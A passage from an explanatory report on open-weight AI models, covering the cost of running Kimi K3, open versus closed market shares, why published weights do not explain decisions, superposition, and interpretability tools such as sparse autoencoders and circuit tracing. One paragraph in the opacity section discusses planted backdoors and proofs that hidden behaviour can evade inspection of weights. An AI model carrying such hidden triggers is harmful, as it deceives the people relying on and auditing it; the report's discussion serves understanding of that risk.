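or 1.4 terabytes. The published files come to 1.56 terabytes, according to the computing company Yotta Labs (2026), because some of the weights take more than 4 bits.

To answer quickly, the model has to be held in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. K3's weights alone require nine accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and Yotta Labs puts the total at about 2 terabytes or more, which requires at least eleven accelerators. They commonly come in servers of eight, so in practice a user needs two servers, or sixteen accelerators. Eight of a newer type with 288 gigabytes each would also be enough. Moonshot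 AI recommends at least 64 accelerators for a service with many users.

K3 uses about 104 billion of its weights, under 4%, to produce each token. Most of its weights are divided into 896 groups called experts, and the model selects 16 experts each time. This saves a lot of calculation but not memory, since the next token may use different experts.

Rental prices vary by chip and contract, so this example assumes a round 5 dollars an hour per accelerator. Running 16 accelerators for all 8,760 hours of a year would cost 16 × 5 × 8,760, or about 700,000 dollars. The 64 that Moonshot AI recommends would cost about 2.8 million dollars.

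Many open-weight models are small enough for a laptop.

| Model | Number of weights | Memory at 4 bits each | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | About 1 billion | 0.5 GB | Almost any recent laptop, and many phones |
| Olmo 3, smaller version | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| Olmo 3, larger version | 32 billion | 16 GB | A laptop with plenty of memory |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Two servers with sixteen accelerators |

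Most people who download models choose small ones. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. In 2025 the average downloaded model had about 20 billion weights, but the median had only 406 million. A small group of well-equipped users raised the average by downloading very large models. The typical user's model would fit on a phone, and a compressed version of Llama 3.2 1B was among the ten most downloaded recent models.

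Suppose a clinic wants a model as good as K3 and generates 2 million tokens of text a day. At 25 dollars per million tokens, the price of Claude Opus 4.8, it would pay 50 dollars a day for output, or about 18,000 dollars a year, plus a charge for the text it sends in. Renting sixteen accelerators to run K3 would cost nearly forty times what the clinic would pay for output. A company with forty times the clinic's workload might break even, and it would gain the independence that Airbnb has.

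The clinic can still buy access to K3 from a host and switch to another if the price rises. But K3's licence requires large hosting companies to have a separate agreement with Moonshot AI, which made the model, so competition among the largest hosts depends partly on Moonshot's consent. A permissive licence, such as Olmo 3's, would remove that control.

### Who uses open models, and who gets the money

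Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter and took over 95% of the revenue, Nagle and Yue found. The difference follows from the prices. If closed models have a share *t* of the tokens and cost *k* times as much as open ones, their share of the revenue is

*tk* / (*tk* + 1 − *t*).

With *t* = 0.8 and *k* = 6, the result is 96%.

A year later, closed models had lost their lead in tokens. The House committees' report includes OpenRouter data for August 2026, when 60% of token requests from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, as Uren notes. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, puts open-weight models' share of tokens at 69.1% in a snapshot from around the middle of the year. MindStudio's *Open Weights vs Closed Weights* reports that open-weight models also overtook closed ones between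 June and August on Vercel, a platform for hosting websites and applications.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | May–September 2025 | Tokens on OpenRouter | Closed models about 80% |
| Nagle and Yue | May–September 2025 | Revenue on OpenRouter | Closed models over 95% |
| Uren, on the House committees' report | August 2026 | Token requests from the US on OpenRouter | Open-weight models 60% |
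| Tunguz | Mid-2026 | Tokens on OpenRouter | Open-weight models 69.1% |
| UA.News | Week to 3 December 2026 | Tokens on OpenRouter, by the laboratory's country | China 73%, US 19% |
| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024–August 2025 | Hugging Face downloads of models under a year old | China 17.1%, US 15.8% |

Closed-model companies can earn most of the revenue even if they handle a minority of the tokens. If they handled 31% of the tokens at six times the price, they would earn 73% of the revenue. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when customers buy access online, and at that ratio they would earn 93%. MindStudio reports that closed laboratories still capture most of the revenue despite losing their lead in tokens. This makes sense if customers send routine work, such as summarizing delivery complaints, to cheap models and pay more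 for difficult work, such as legal opinions, since each token counts the same in either case.

None of these figures covers the whole market. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of global spending on running models, according to MIT Sloan, and Nagle says it attracts people more willing than most to use open models, because its purpose is to let them switch. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data, partly because of its limited selection of models and users. OpenRouter's figures also exclude chatbot subscriptions, most of which are for closed models. These gaps make open models look more important than they are.

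OpenRouter's data can also understate use, because it leaves out companies that run models on their own machines. Airbnb's 80,000 daily exchanges would not show up there if it ran the model itself. The House committees warn that spending data from such services could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. They don't have a total, and they call their three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb told CNBC that it mainly uses American models and makes limited use of Chinese ones.

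Cheap models may also have created new work instead of taking it from closed models. UA.News reports that the number of paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, while spending rose 7.6-fold, so the average price per token fell by 83%. Customers may have moved to cheaper models, and suppliers may have cut their prices. Only price cuts by the closed suppliers would show that open models had weakened them, and the average price doesn't show how much each change contributed to the fall.

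Nagle and Yue also found that many customers in 2025 used a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored higher on standard tests. They calculated that if all those customers had switched, average prices would have fallen by over 70%, and customers across the whole market would have saved about $24.8 billion that year. Other ways of extending the OpenRouter data to the whole market gave savings of between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

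The customers may have had sensible reasons for staying with closed models. They might trust a familiar brand, want to avoid a foreign model, or face high costs in rewriting their software, and the test scores might miss something they care about. Each of these would give a closed-model company some power that a free competitor does not remove. The large rise in open models' share since then suggests that some of the reluctance was temporary, at least among OpenRouter's customers.

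Download figures give a different picture because they measure how many people obtain a model, not what they do with it. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download of a model per user per day, so a DoorDash engineer whose copy will serve millions of customers counts the same as a student who tries the model once. They measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of each developer's share of downloads. It equals 1 if one developer has every download and 0.1 if ten developers have a tenth each.

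By this measure, downloads became much less concentrated after 2022. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads, but by 2025 their share was marginal. The share of all companies combined fell from about 69% to 37%, while that of individuals with no declared affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. Concentration began to rise again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together reached 14% of downloads.

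Some of the spread comes from people who repackage other developers' models. Three groups that mostly convert existing models into formats that run on ordinary computers account for over 22% of recent downloads. They let people without expensive hardware use the models, but they depend on a larger developer to make them. Longpre and colleagues sometimes credit a download to the repackager and sometimes to the original developer, and both choices are reasonable. Four of the nine authors work for Hugging Face, which gave the group unusually complete data but also an interest in how important the site appears.

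### How far behind are open models?

Customers can replace a closed model with an open one only if the open one is good enough. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, a figure cited in Mahmood's (2026) testimony to Congress. This roughly indicates the gap between open and closed models, because most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Nagle and Yue compared open and closed models directly and found that open models usually caught up on the main tests within three to six months, and that the wait was getting shorter. The gap also differs by field, and the House committees no longer think it safe to assume a six-month American lead in cybersecurity.

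If open models trail the best closed models by several months, the lag matters little to a company that summarises support calls, since last year's best model may do that well enough, but a great deal to a software company whose competitors use the newest model. So even a constant lag would leave the companies that own the most advanced models with power over some customers and very little over others.

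Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the gap in capability will matter less over time, even if the richest companies keep increasing their spending. They start from a formula that other researchers fitted to earlier models:

*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7.

*C* is the amount of computation used in training, and *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes. Because the exponent is small, ten times as much computation reduces the rest of the loss by only about 30%.

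Gundlach and colleagues then imagine two developers who both start by spending 1,000 dollars on a model. The poorer one keeps spending 1,000 dollars on every model, while the richer one multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better training methods make the same computation 2.8 times as effective.

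The richer developer pulls ahead at first, and the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, when that developer is spending tens of thousands of dollars on a model. After ten years it is spending about 336 million dollars, but the difference has fallen to about 0.09 because both models' losses are close to the lower limit of 1.7 and more spending can reduce them only slightly.

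The calculation assumes that the poorer developer learns every improvement in training methods as soon as the richer one does, but companies keep many of their methods secret. If the poorer developer learned none of them and gained only from better chips, the difference would peak at about 0.55 after nearly six years and would still be about 0.49 after ten years, instead of 0.09. Real developers fall between these extremes. The argument therefore depends more on companies sharing their methods than on their publishing finished models. Moonshot AI's technical reports may do more to narrow the gap than its weights, because few people can train a model of K3's size but many can apply a better method to a smaller one.

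A small difference in loss may also correspond to a large difference in usefulness. If a task has many steps and one mistake ruins the result, a slightly more accurate model can succeed far more often. When Gundlach and colleagues extended their calculation to such tasks, they found that the richer developer keeps its advantage for longer. They are also unsure whether the argument holds for newer training methods. Their formula describes models that learn to imitate a fixed body of text, whereas reinforcement learning lets a model go beyond its examples, and more computation may keep improving results there. Much of the recent improvement in models such as GLM-5.3 came from training after the imitation stage.

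The paper's evidence from actual models is mixed. Among models sold at similar low prices, the best had come much closer to the overall leaders on a test of general knowledge. But when models were compared by size, a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap was constant or growing. This suggests cheap access to good models is spreading faster than the ability to make them.

### Has power spread or moved?

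Chinese laboratories are the clearest winners from open release so far. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) attributes their approach to US export controls, which limit their access to advanced chips. Since they cannot match American companies' computing power, they spread cheap models that are nearly as good as American ones. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes the result as a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage", according to The News. Chinese industry uses the models in factories and logistics, and the data from that use helps improve them.

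The House committees see this as a deliberate effort to make other countries dependent. They say Chinese developers are running at heavy losses, supported by state funds and subsidised computing, and have begun to tighten their terms now that foreign companies have adopted the models. They compare the situation to that of Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks and which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove.

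Open weights are poorly suited to creating dependence, because the developer gives up control over every copy. Beijing could stop the release of future Qwen models but could not switch off the ones Airbnb already uses. The committees have a stronger argument when they say that copies are hard to trace. A company can adapt and rename a model and build it into a product without telling anyone where it came from, so a customer who wanted to avoid Chinese models might not know which products contain them.

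Uren finds the committees' account of the security risks "a bit handwavy" but agrees that American companies will keep using Chinese models until they have a good domestic alternative. The large American companies have started to respond. UA.News reports that Amazon released its first open-weight model in late 2026 and that Nvidia plans to expand its Nemotron family. This is some evidence that weaker competitors put pressure on the strongest companies by publishing their weights. It also fits Widder and colleagues' argument, because both Amazon and Nvidia make money from the computing that free models need. Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, told CNBC that open models may direct work to companies' cloud services and hardware, but that lasting revenue from the models themselves is uncertain.

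Nvidia is also buying Hugging Face, the main site where people obtain open models. It confirmed the $12.93 billion purchase in September 2026 and promised to keep the site open, according to The Next Web. Nvidia would then make many of the chips that open models run on, publish its own models, and own the site that distributes its competitors' models. It could favour its own models in search results, or support its own chips better than other manufacturers' chips. The promise to keep the site open is voluntary, like Meta's past commitment to open models, and Nvidia's interests could change.

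If Nvidia broke the promise, users could publish models on another site where the licences allow sharing, and even K3's 1.56 terabytes fit on a single hard drive. Replacing the sixteen accelerators that K3 needs would be much harder, because few companies make them. Open release has therefore taken some power from the companies that own models, but much of it has gone to the companies that own the hardware and to businesses large enough to run the models themselves. The clinic has more suppliers and lower prices than it would without open models, but it still can't run the best of them on its own.

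## If anyone can read the weights, why can no one read off the reason for a decision?

Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 can compute its answers, but nobody can read the weights to find out why the model gave a particular one. Even its developer, Moonshot AI, can't do this, so giving outsiders the same weights doesn't enable them to do it.

### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how a learned system reaches its outputs. *Data over dialogue* (2025), an article about AI in medicine, calls them intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch. Intentional concealment means a company keeps a system's components to itself. Technical illiteracy means a user lacks the knowledge to understand them. Cognitive mismatch is the gap between how a machine optimises huge numbers of variables at once and how people reason, and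 it affects experts as well as laypeople.

According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Burrell thought the distinction mattered because each kind of opacity calls for a different remedy. Open release is a remedy for concealment. Suppose again that a hospital refuses a patient a scarce drug on a model's advice. If the model is open-weight, its developer can't withhold the weights from her lawyer, but the hospital can still hide which version it ran and what it entered about her. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls this kind of opacity "shallow" because it is a matter of power structures. People worried about corporate control have more reason to attack it than any other kind.

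Release also helps with technical illiteracy. The patient can't make sense of the files, but her lawyer can hire an expert on such models, who can examine them without the developer's permission.

Cognitive mismatch remains, because the expert still faces 2.8 trillion unlabelled numbers. In Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, the computer scientist Andrea Vedaldi imagines a network trained on old mammograms, labelled to show which women later developed breast cancer. The network might learn to predict cancer from marks in the tissue that doctors don't know about. Even a perfect report of what it had detected would be hard to turn into an explanation, because doctors would have no name for those marks.

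The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that people often overstate technical opacity, and that organisations use trade secrecy and the fear of cheating to hide their own bad choices. Even if nobody can follow a system's computation, an organisation can disclose what kind of data it was trained on and its error rates for different groups. Amazon, for example, tested its system for screening job applicants and found that it disadvantaged women. Similar tests at the hospital might show that the model wrongly advises against treatment twice as often for older patients as for younger ones. That would be a good reason to investigate, and the hospital could publish the figures without publishing any weights. But the patient still wouldn't know why the model advised against treating her.

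### Source code and weights

In the text published by Nvidia, the signatories of the July 2026 letter compare open weights to open-source software, which they say showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". Whether the comparison works depends on what a reader can learn from source code and from weights.

Programmers write out a program's steps in source code. One line of a hospital's program might advise against a drug if a patient's kidney score is below 30. If the patient scored 28, that line is the reason for the advice. A tester who reads the line can check it with just one score below 30 and one above, because the program treats all the scores on each side alike. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) explain in *Accountable Algorithms* that an analyst who combines reading and testing in this way can draw conclusions about a whole class of inputs from a single test.

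Weights come from optimisation, which adjusts them only to improve the model's predictions. Nobody chose a weight to represent kidney disease, and nothing in the procedure favours an arrangement that people can follow. Part of the file might read 0.013, −0.207, 0.442, and the middle number is −0.207 rather than −0.3 only because it worked better with all the others. A tester can't see from the weights at what score the model's advice changes, so she has to try scores of 28, 29 and 30, and then try them again for a patient of a different age.

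Kroll and colleagues point out that the source code developers write for a learned system reveals only the learning method, not the decision rule that the system derived from its data. The weights contain that rule in a form closer to a compiled program, which a computer can run but people can barely read. The weights are even harder to interpret than a compiled program because they were never translated from a readable original that somebody wrote.

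Dean Pomerleau ran into this problem in 1991, as Scientific American recounts. As a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, he trained a small neural network to steer a Humvee by imitating his driving. It worked well until the vehicle approached a bridge and swerved. Pomerleau had built the system and had all its weights, but he found the cause only after extensively testing how the network responded to different images. It had been using roadside grass to judge the road's direction, which failed at the bridge.

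The signatories' comparison is therefore partly right. People who have the weights can run millions of tests without asking the owner, and publish an improved version. But repairs are much less certain than in ordinary software. A programmer who finds a faulty line can replace it and show why the fault has gone. Someone who finds that a model gives dangerous medical advice can fine-tune it on better examples, but that changes many weights at once, and she can find out only by further testing whether the advice has improved in general or just in the cases she tried.

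Open-source software also has a less reassuring record than the letter implies. In 2011, a flaw known as Heartbleed entered OpenSSL, free security software used by hundreds of thousands of web servers. Nobody identified it until 2014, according to Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, although the code was public and thousands of skilled people worked with it. Kroll and colleagues add that it was a common kind of programming error, but the best commercial tools for finding such errors missed it because its structure differed slightly from what they were designed to recognise. Still, once someone had found Heartbleed, programmers could say exactly what was wrong, which nobody can yet do for most faults in a large neural network.

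### Why source code isn't enough either

Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing source code would not make automated decisions accountable, and that disclosure is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a decision process is fair.

Publishing code is insufficient partly because the code doesn't show what happened on a particular occasion. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), a shorter, earlier version of their argument, gives the example of a lottery. The published program may draw winners fairly, but an official could run it repeatedly and announce only the result he liked. Similarly, published weights don't prove that the hospital used them for this patient. Her lawyer may not be able to repeat the decision, because language models usually choose each token partly at random. To get the same answer, the lawyer would need the weights, the hospital's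 exact input and a record of the random numbers.

Disclosure is often unnecessary because an organisation can prove some facts about a system while keeping the rest secret. Kroll and colleagues focus on procedural regularity, meaning that an organisation applies the same announced rules in every case. One of their tools is a cryptographic commitment. Before it makes any decisions, the hospital calculates a short code from the model's files and publishes the code. In a dispute, a court's expert can check that the files the hospital produces match the code, so the hospital can't substitute a more defensible model afterwards. Other techniques can prove that a decision followed from those files without making them public. A closed model used this way could give the patient an assurance that she wouldn't get from an open model whose use nobody had recorded.

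The assurance is limited, as Kroll and colleagues accept. Procedural regularity doesn't show that a rule is good, since a hospital that refused every patient over 60 would also be following a regular procedure. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, objects more broadly that technical tools can't prevent discrimination on their own, because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code. Kroll and colleagues (2016) give an example that supports her. A lender may be barred from considering race, but an applicant's address can strongly suggest it. The lender could therefore prove that it never gave the system anyone's race and still make racially biased decisions.

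*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) sets out ten limits of transparency as an ideal. It criticises the assumption that being able to see a system means being able to know how it works and govern it. Even if the patient's lawyer understood the weights she had downloaded, understanding them would give her no power over the hospital.

### How a network can store three features in two units

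A neural network is made of many small units, each of which uses some of the weights to combine the numbers it receives and passes on a single number, called its activity. If one unit stood for kidney disease and another for pregnancy, an expert could tell what the network was representing by checking which units were active. But most units in large models don't correspond to a single recognisable thing. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a pattern of activity across several units. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, credits the idea to Elhage and colleagues, who studied it in small artificial networks in 2022.

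Suppose a network has to keep track of three features of a patient (kidney disease, pregnancy and a drug allergy) with only two units, A and B. It can represent each feature as an arrow of length 1 on a flat surface, where A's activity is the horizontal coordinate and B's is the vertical one. The arrows point 120 degrees apart:

- kidney disease: (1, 0)
- pregnancy: (−0.5, 0.87)
- allergy: (−0.5, −0.87)

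If a patient has more than one of these features, the network adds their arrows. To read a feature back, it multiplies A's activity by the first coordinate of that feature's arrow and B's by the second, and adds the results. For a patient who has only kidney disease, A is 1 and B is 0, so the reading for the allergy is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × (−0.87) = −0.5. The network then changes any negative reading to zero.

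| Features present | Unit A | Unit B | Readings (kidney, pregnancy, allergy) | After changing negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Pregnancy | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Allergy | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Kidney disease and pregnancy | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

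With one feature present, the network recovers it perfectly. With two, it identifies the right ones but recovers each at only half its true strength. With all three, the arrows cancel out, and the network can't distinguish this patient from one who has none.

Training only reduces mistakes, and it can still favour this arrangement because rare features seldom occur together. If each of the three features occurs independently in 1% of patients, only about 3 patients in 10,000 have two or more of them. A network that gave each unit its own feature and ignored the third would be wrong about 100 patients in 10,000. Sharing the units therefore produces far fewer mistakes.

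The drawback is that no unit stands for one feature. Unit A responds to all three features, and an activity of −0.5 could mean pregnancy or an allergy. To tell which, an expert has to look at both units and know which direction represents each feature. In this example the directions are known in advance, but someone who downloads a model gets the weights without a list of features. The individual weights don't have a fixed meaning either. Here they are the coordinates of the three arrows, and turning all the arrows by the same angle would change the weights without changing any of the readings.

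Large models have much more room for this kind of sharing. In a space with *n* dimensions, at most *n* directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A layer with thousands of units could therefore represent many more features than it has units, with little interference as long as only a few features are present at once. Each feature would involve many units that also contribute to other features, and the next layer would combine these mixtures into new ones. Researchers can recover some of the directions, but the published files don't label them.

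### Which properties make a network opaque?

Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity that people often confuse when they call neural networks opaque. A network has inference-opacity if experts who inspect it can't say, in general, why it produces a given output from a given input. It has training-opacity if they can't say how its training data produced its weights. He compares the two matching kinds of explanation to two reasons a doctor might give for a cancer diagnosis: a patch on the X-ray looks like a tumour, or the patient's symptoms are identical to those of earlier patients who had cancer.

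He then asks which of five common properties of neural networks is enough to cause each kind of opacity. To test a property, he adds it to a model that people can easily understand, such as a short list of if-then rules, and checks whether the model becomes opaque.

| Property | What it means | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has an overwhelming number of weights | Yes | No |
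| Continuity | It calculates with continuous quantities, not just yes or no | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Its output doesn't always change in proportion to its input | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Its internal quantities have no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | It learns from small batches of data, one after another | No | Yes, unless the order makes no difference to the result |

Søgaard uses everyday examples to rule out most of the suspected causes of opacity. A tax that starts above a certain income is nonlinear, and people understand it. Physicists treat mass as a single quantity even though it is the product of volume and density, so an internal quantity that combines several inputs isn't hard to understand in itself. The two-unit network above supports his argument. It is continuous and nonlinear, and neither unit has a meaning of its own, but a person can work through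 all of its states in a few minutes.

Incrementality causes training-opacity even in a tiny network. Thousands or millions of examples may have changed each weight in a network with just two, and the same examples in another order could have produced different values. Without a record of that order, nobody can reconstruct how the weights got their values.

According to Søgaard, access to what led a network to its weights depends on whether its training history is available. Fuller releases such as Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon therefore reduce training-opacity in a way that Kimi K3's release does not. But a training history can still be hard to understand. For a model with 7 billion weights trained for a million steps, it would include up to 7 quadrillion adjustments.

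Inference-opacity is harder to reduce by publishing, because extra documents don't make the model smaller. Søgaard stresses that nothing in the computation is hidden, and that a computer could print out every step. A person doing one multiplication per second, without sleeping, would need about 3,300 years to check the roughly 104 billion behind a single token from Kimi K3. Some methods can remove 95% of a network's weights with only a small loss of performance, but if that worked on Kimi K3, 140 billion weights would still remain.

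Any explanation short enough to understand must therefore leave out almost everything. Søgaard compares this to summarising *The Lord of the Rings* on one page. The patient needs an account that is both understandable and true, and each requirement makes the other harder to meet.

Size may not be the only thing that makes a decision hard to explain, though. It also matters how much of the model that decision uses. A decision tree is a model that sorts cases through a series of questions, each depending on the answer to the last. If a balanced tree with yes-or-no questions has a million possible endpoints, nobody can grasp the whole tree, so it is opaque by Søgaard's definition. But any single case passes through only about 20 questions, and those 20 answers would give the patient a complete reason. A neural network is worse for her because a large part of it contributes to every answer. Kimi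 K3 leaves most of its weights idle but still uses billions of them.

### What inspection can't rule out

Philosophers disagree about whether this opacity is permanent. Søgaard thinks neural networks are just too complex for people to follow, so better summaries may still be possible. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) agrees that the number of weights and connections makes learned systems opaque in practice, but argues that they are often opaque in principle too, because the system forms its own model of the patterns in its data. Superposition doesn't settle the disagreement. Søgaard would be right if researchers could find and name every direction, but some directions may not match any concept people have, as with the unknown marks in Vedaldi's mammograms.

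Kroll and colleagues cite a theorem by H. G. Rice, which implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property (unless all programs have that property or none do). The theorem doesn't rule out checking a particular neural network. A network performs a fixed number of calculations on an input of limited length, so a tester could in theory try every input, but in practice there are far too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible inputs only ten tokens long. A computer that had tested a billion of them every second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶.

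A model can therefore pass a million tests and still behave badly in a case that nobody tried. This is most worrying if someone has planted the behaviour deliberately. Kroll and colleagues describe back doors, changes that make software misbehave only when it receives a special input known to the attacker. Programmers hold a contest to write code that looks innocent to other programmers but does something malicious, such as miscounting votes. Weights are harder to read than code. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, a developer can hide behaviour in some kinds of learned model so that no feasible examination will detect it, even with full access to the weights. Inspecting published weights therefore cannot always rule out hidden behaviour, although the proof doesn't show that anyone has planted it in a model people use.

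Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable and need not make the logic of critical decisions inscrutable. The claim is too strong if it means that an expert can trace an answer through Kimi K3's weights, but it is more convincing when applied to the decisions of the people who build and use such systems. Kroll and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that choosing an uninterpretable system over an interpretable one is itself a design decision. A hospital that can't explain why its model advised against treating a patient can still explain why it bought the model, how it tested it, and whether it considered a simpler one that its doctors could interpret.

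## How far has research on published models come in explaining what they do?

Researchers can now find and name some of the patterns a language model uses internally, and for some short prompts they can trace how those patterns led to the answer. They can't yet do this for every answer. Much of the leading work came from Anthropic, which studied its own closed models.

### What outsiders can do with the weights

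Someone who uses a closed model through a programming interface can learn a lot by varying the text she sends. If she raises a patient's kidney score from 28 to 35 and the model's advice changes, she knows that the score mattered in this case, but she can't see how the model used it to produce the advice.

With the weights, she can record the activity of every unit in every layer, or stage, of the calculation. She can also change some of that activity partway through and compare the new output with the old one. This tests whether the model's advice against the drug depended on the activity she changed, while recording alone shows only that the activity was present when the model gave the advice. Tse and colleagues count this kind of research among the benefits of open weights, because some of it needs direct access to the weights, which programming interfaces don't give.

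A researcher studying a published model still has to know which patterns to look for. Single units are a poor guide to these patterns because of superposition, in which a network stores many features across the same few units.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite a model's activity as a short list of active features. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the standard form. Let *x* be the list of *n* activities at one point in the model. An encoder turns it into a much longer list, *f*, and a decoder tries to rebuild *x* from *f*:

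*f* = σ(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*_dec

Each column of *W*_dec is a direction, and each entry in *f* gives the strength of one direction. The function σ sets every entry below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the autoencoder's own weights (the *W*s and *b*s) to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₀.

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activity. The second is the number of nonzero entries in *f*, multiplied by λ, a weight the researchers choose.

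The method works because it penalises each active entry. The small network that stored kidney disease, pregnancy and a drug allergy in two units represented them with the activities (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An autoencoder could learn separate directions for each unit's positive and negative activity. It could then rebuild the activity for any of the three conditions perfectly, but pregnancy and the allergy would each need two active entries, so the total penalty for three patients, one with each condition, would be 5λ. If it learned the network's three arrows instead, each condition would need one entry, and the total penalty would be 3λ. Training therefore favours the arrows, even though the autoencoder isn't given the conditions that the network stores.

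Researchers have to name the directions the autoencoder finds, which they also call features. They look at the texts in which a feature is most active and guess what those texts have in common. Often they have another language model make the guess, then test it by asking that model to predict how active the feature will be in other texts. Researchers can also test a feature by increasing its activity and watching how the model's output changes. In a Google DeepMind demonstration, a model asked about its preferences normally replied that it had none, but it replied that it liked plundering when a set of "pirate" features was switched on.

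These tools are expensive to make. McDougall and colleagues trained autoencoders for every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion weights, and published them under a permissive licence. Google DeepMind said in its announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), that this was to its knowledge the largest release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory. The work required storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly 70,000 times the size of Kimi K3's published files. The tools have more than a trillion weights in total, while the ten Gemma models they describe (five sizes, each in two versions) have about 89 billion. Many of the tools cover the same layer at different settings, so a model can be studied for less, but few hospitals or universities could pay for anything similar.

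### Tracing an answer

A list of active features doesn't show how they combined to produce an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) connects them in an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others, and to the output, on a single prompt.

Language models have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each token. The method works as follows:

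1. The researchers train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the output of the MLPs, and put its features in their place.
2. They run the original model on the prompt, record how its attention layers moved information, and hold that fixed.
3. They add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original, so that both give the same output for this prompt.
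4. They calculate each feature's contribution to every later one by multiplying its activity by the weight of the connection.
5. They delete the features and connections that matter least, group similar features by hand, and form a hypothesis about what the model did.
6. They test the hypothesis by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

The fourth step is to add up the contributions, which works because the attention is fixed. In an example with invented numbers, if a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.6, it contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If a "capital" feature contributes another 0.5, "say Austin" receives a total of 1.7.

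Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph suggested two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct shortcut. To test this, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, which they had found using the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features, it named other state capitals.

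This comes close to explaining a decision. It gives the intermediate step behind one answer in words anyone can understand, and an experiment supports it. But Lindsey and colleagues chose this example because it worked. Judging their own tool, they estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If that rate held for a hospital's cases, about three out of four refused patients would get no explanation, and a medical record is much longer and messier than a sentence about Dallas.

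The method loses information at several steps. In a smaller test model with 18 layers, the replacement without corrections predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. Adding corrections makes the outputs match, but nobody can interpret the corrections. Deleting the least important features cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph accounted for. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers simplify it further by hand.

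Holding the attention fixed also means that the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the phrase "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". In the graph, the word "National" had hardly any influence. They suspect that the word mainly affected where the model's attention went, which the method didn't explain. A graph of the hospital's decision could omit why the model relied on one line of a patient's record and ignored another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues have since added some of this missing information to the graphs (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025).

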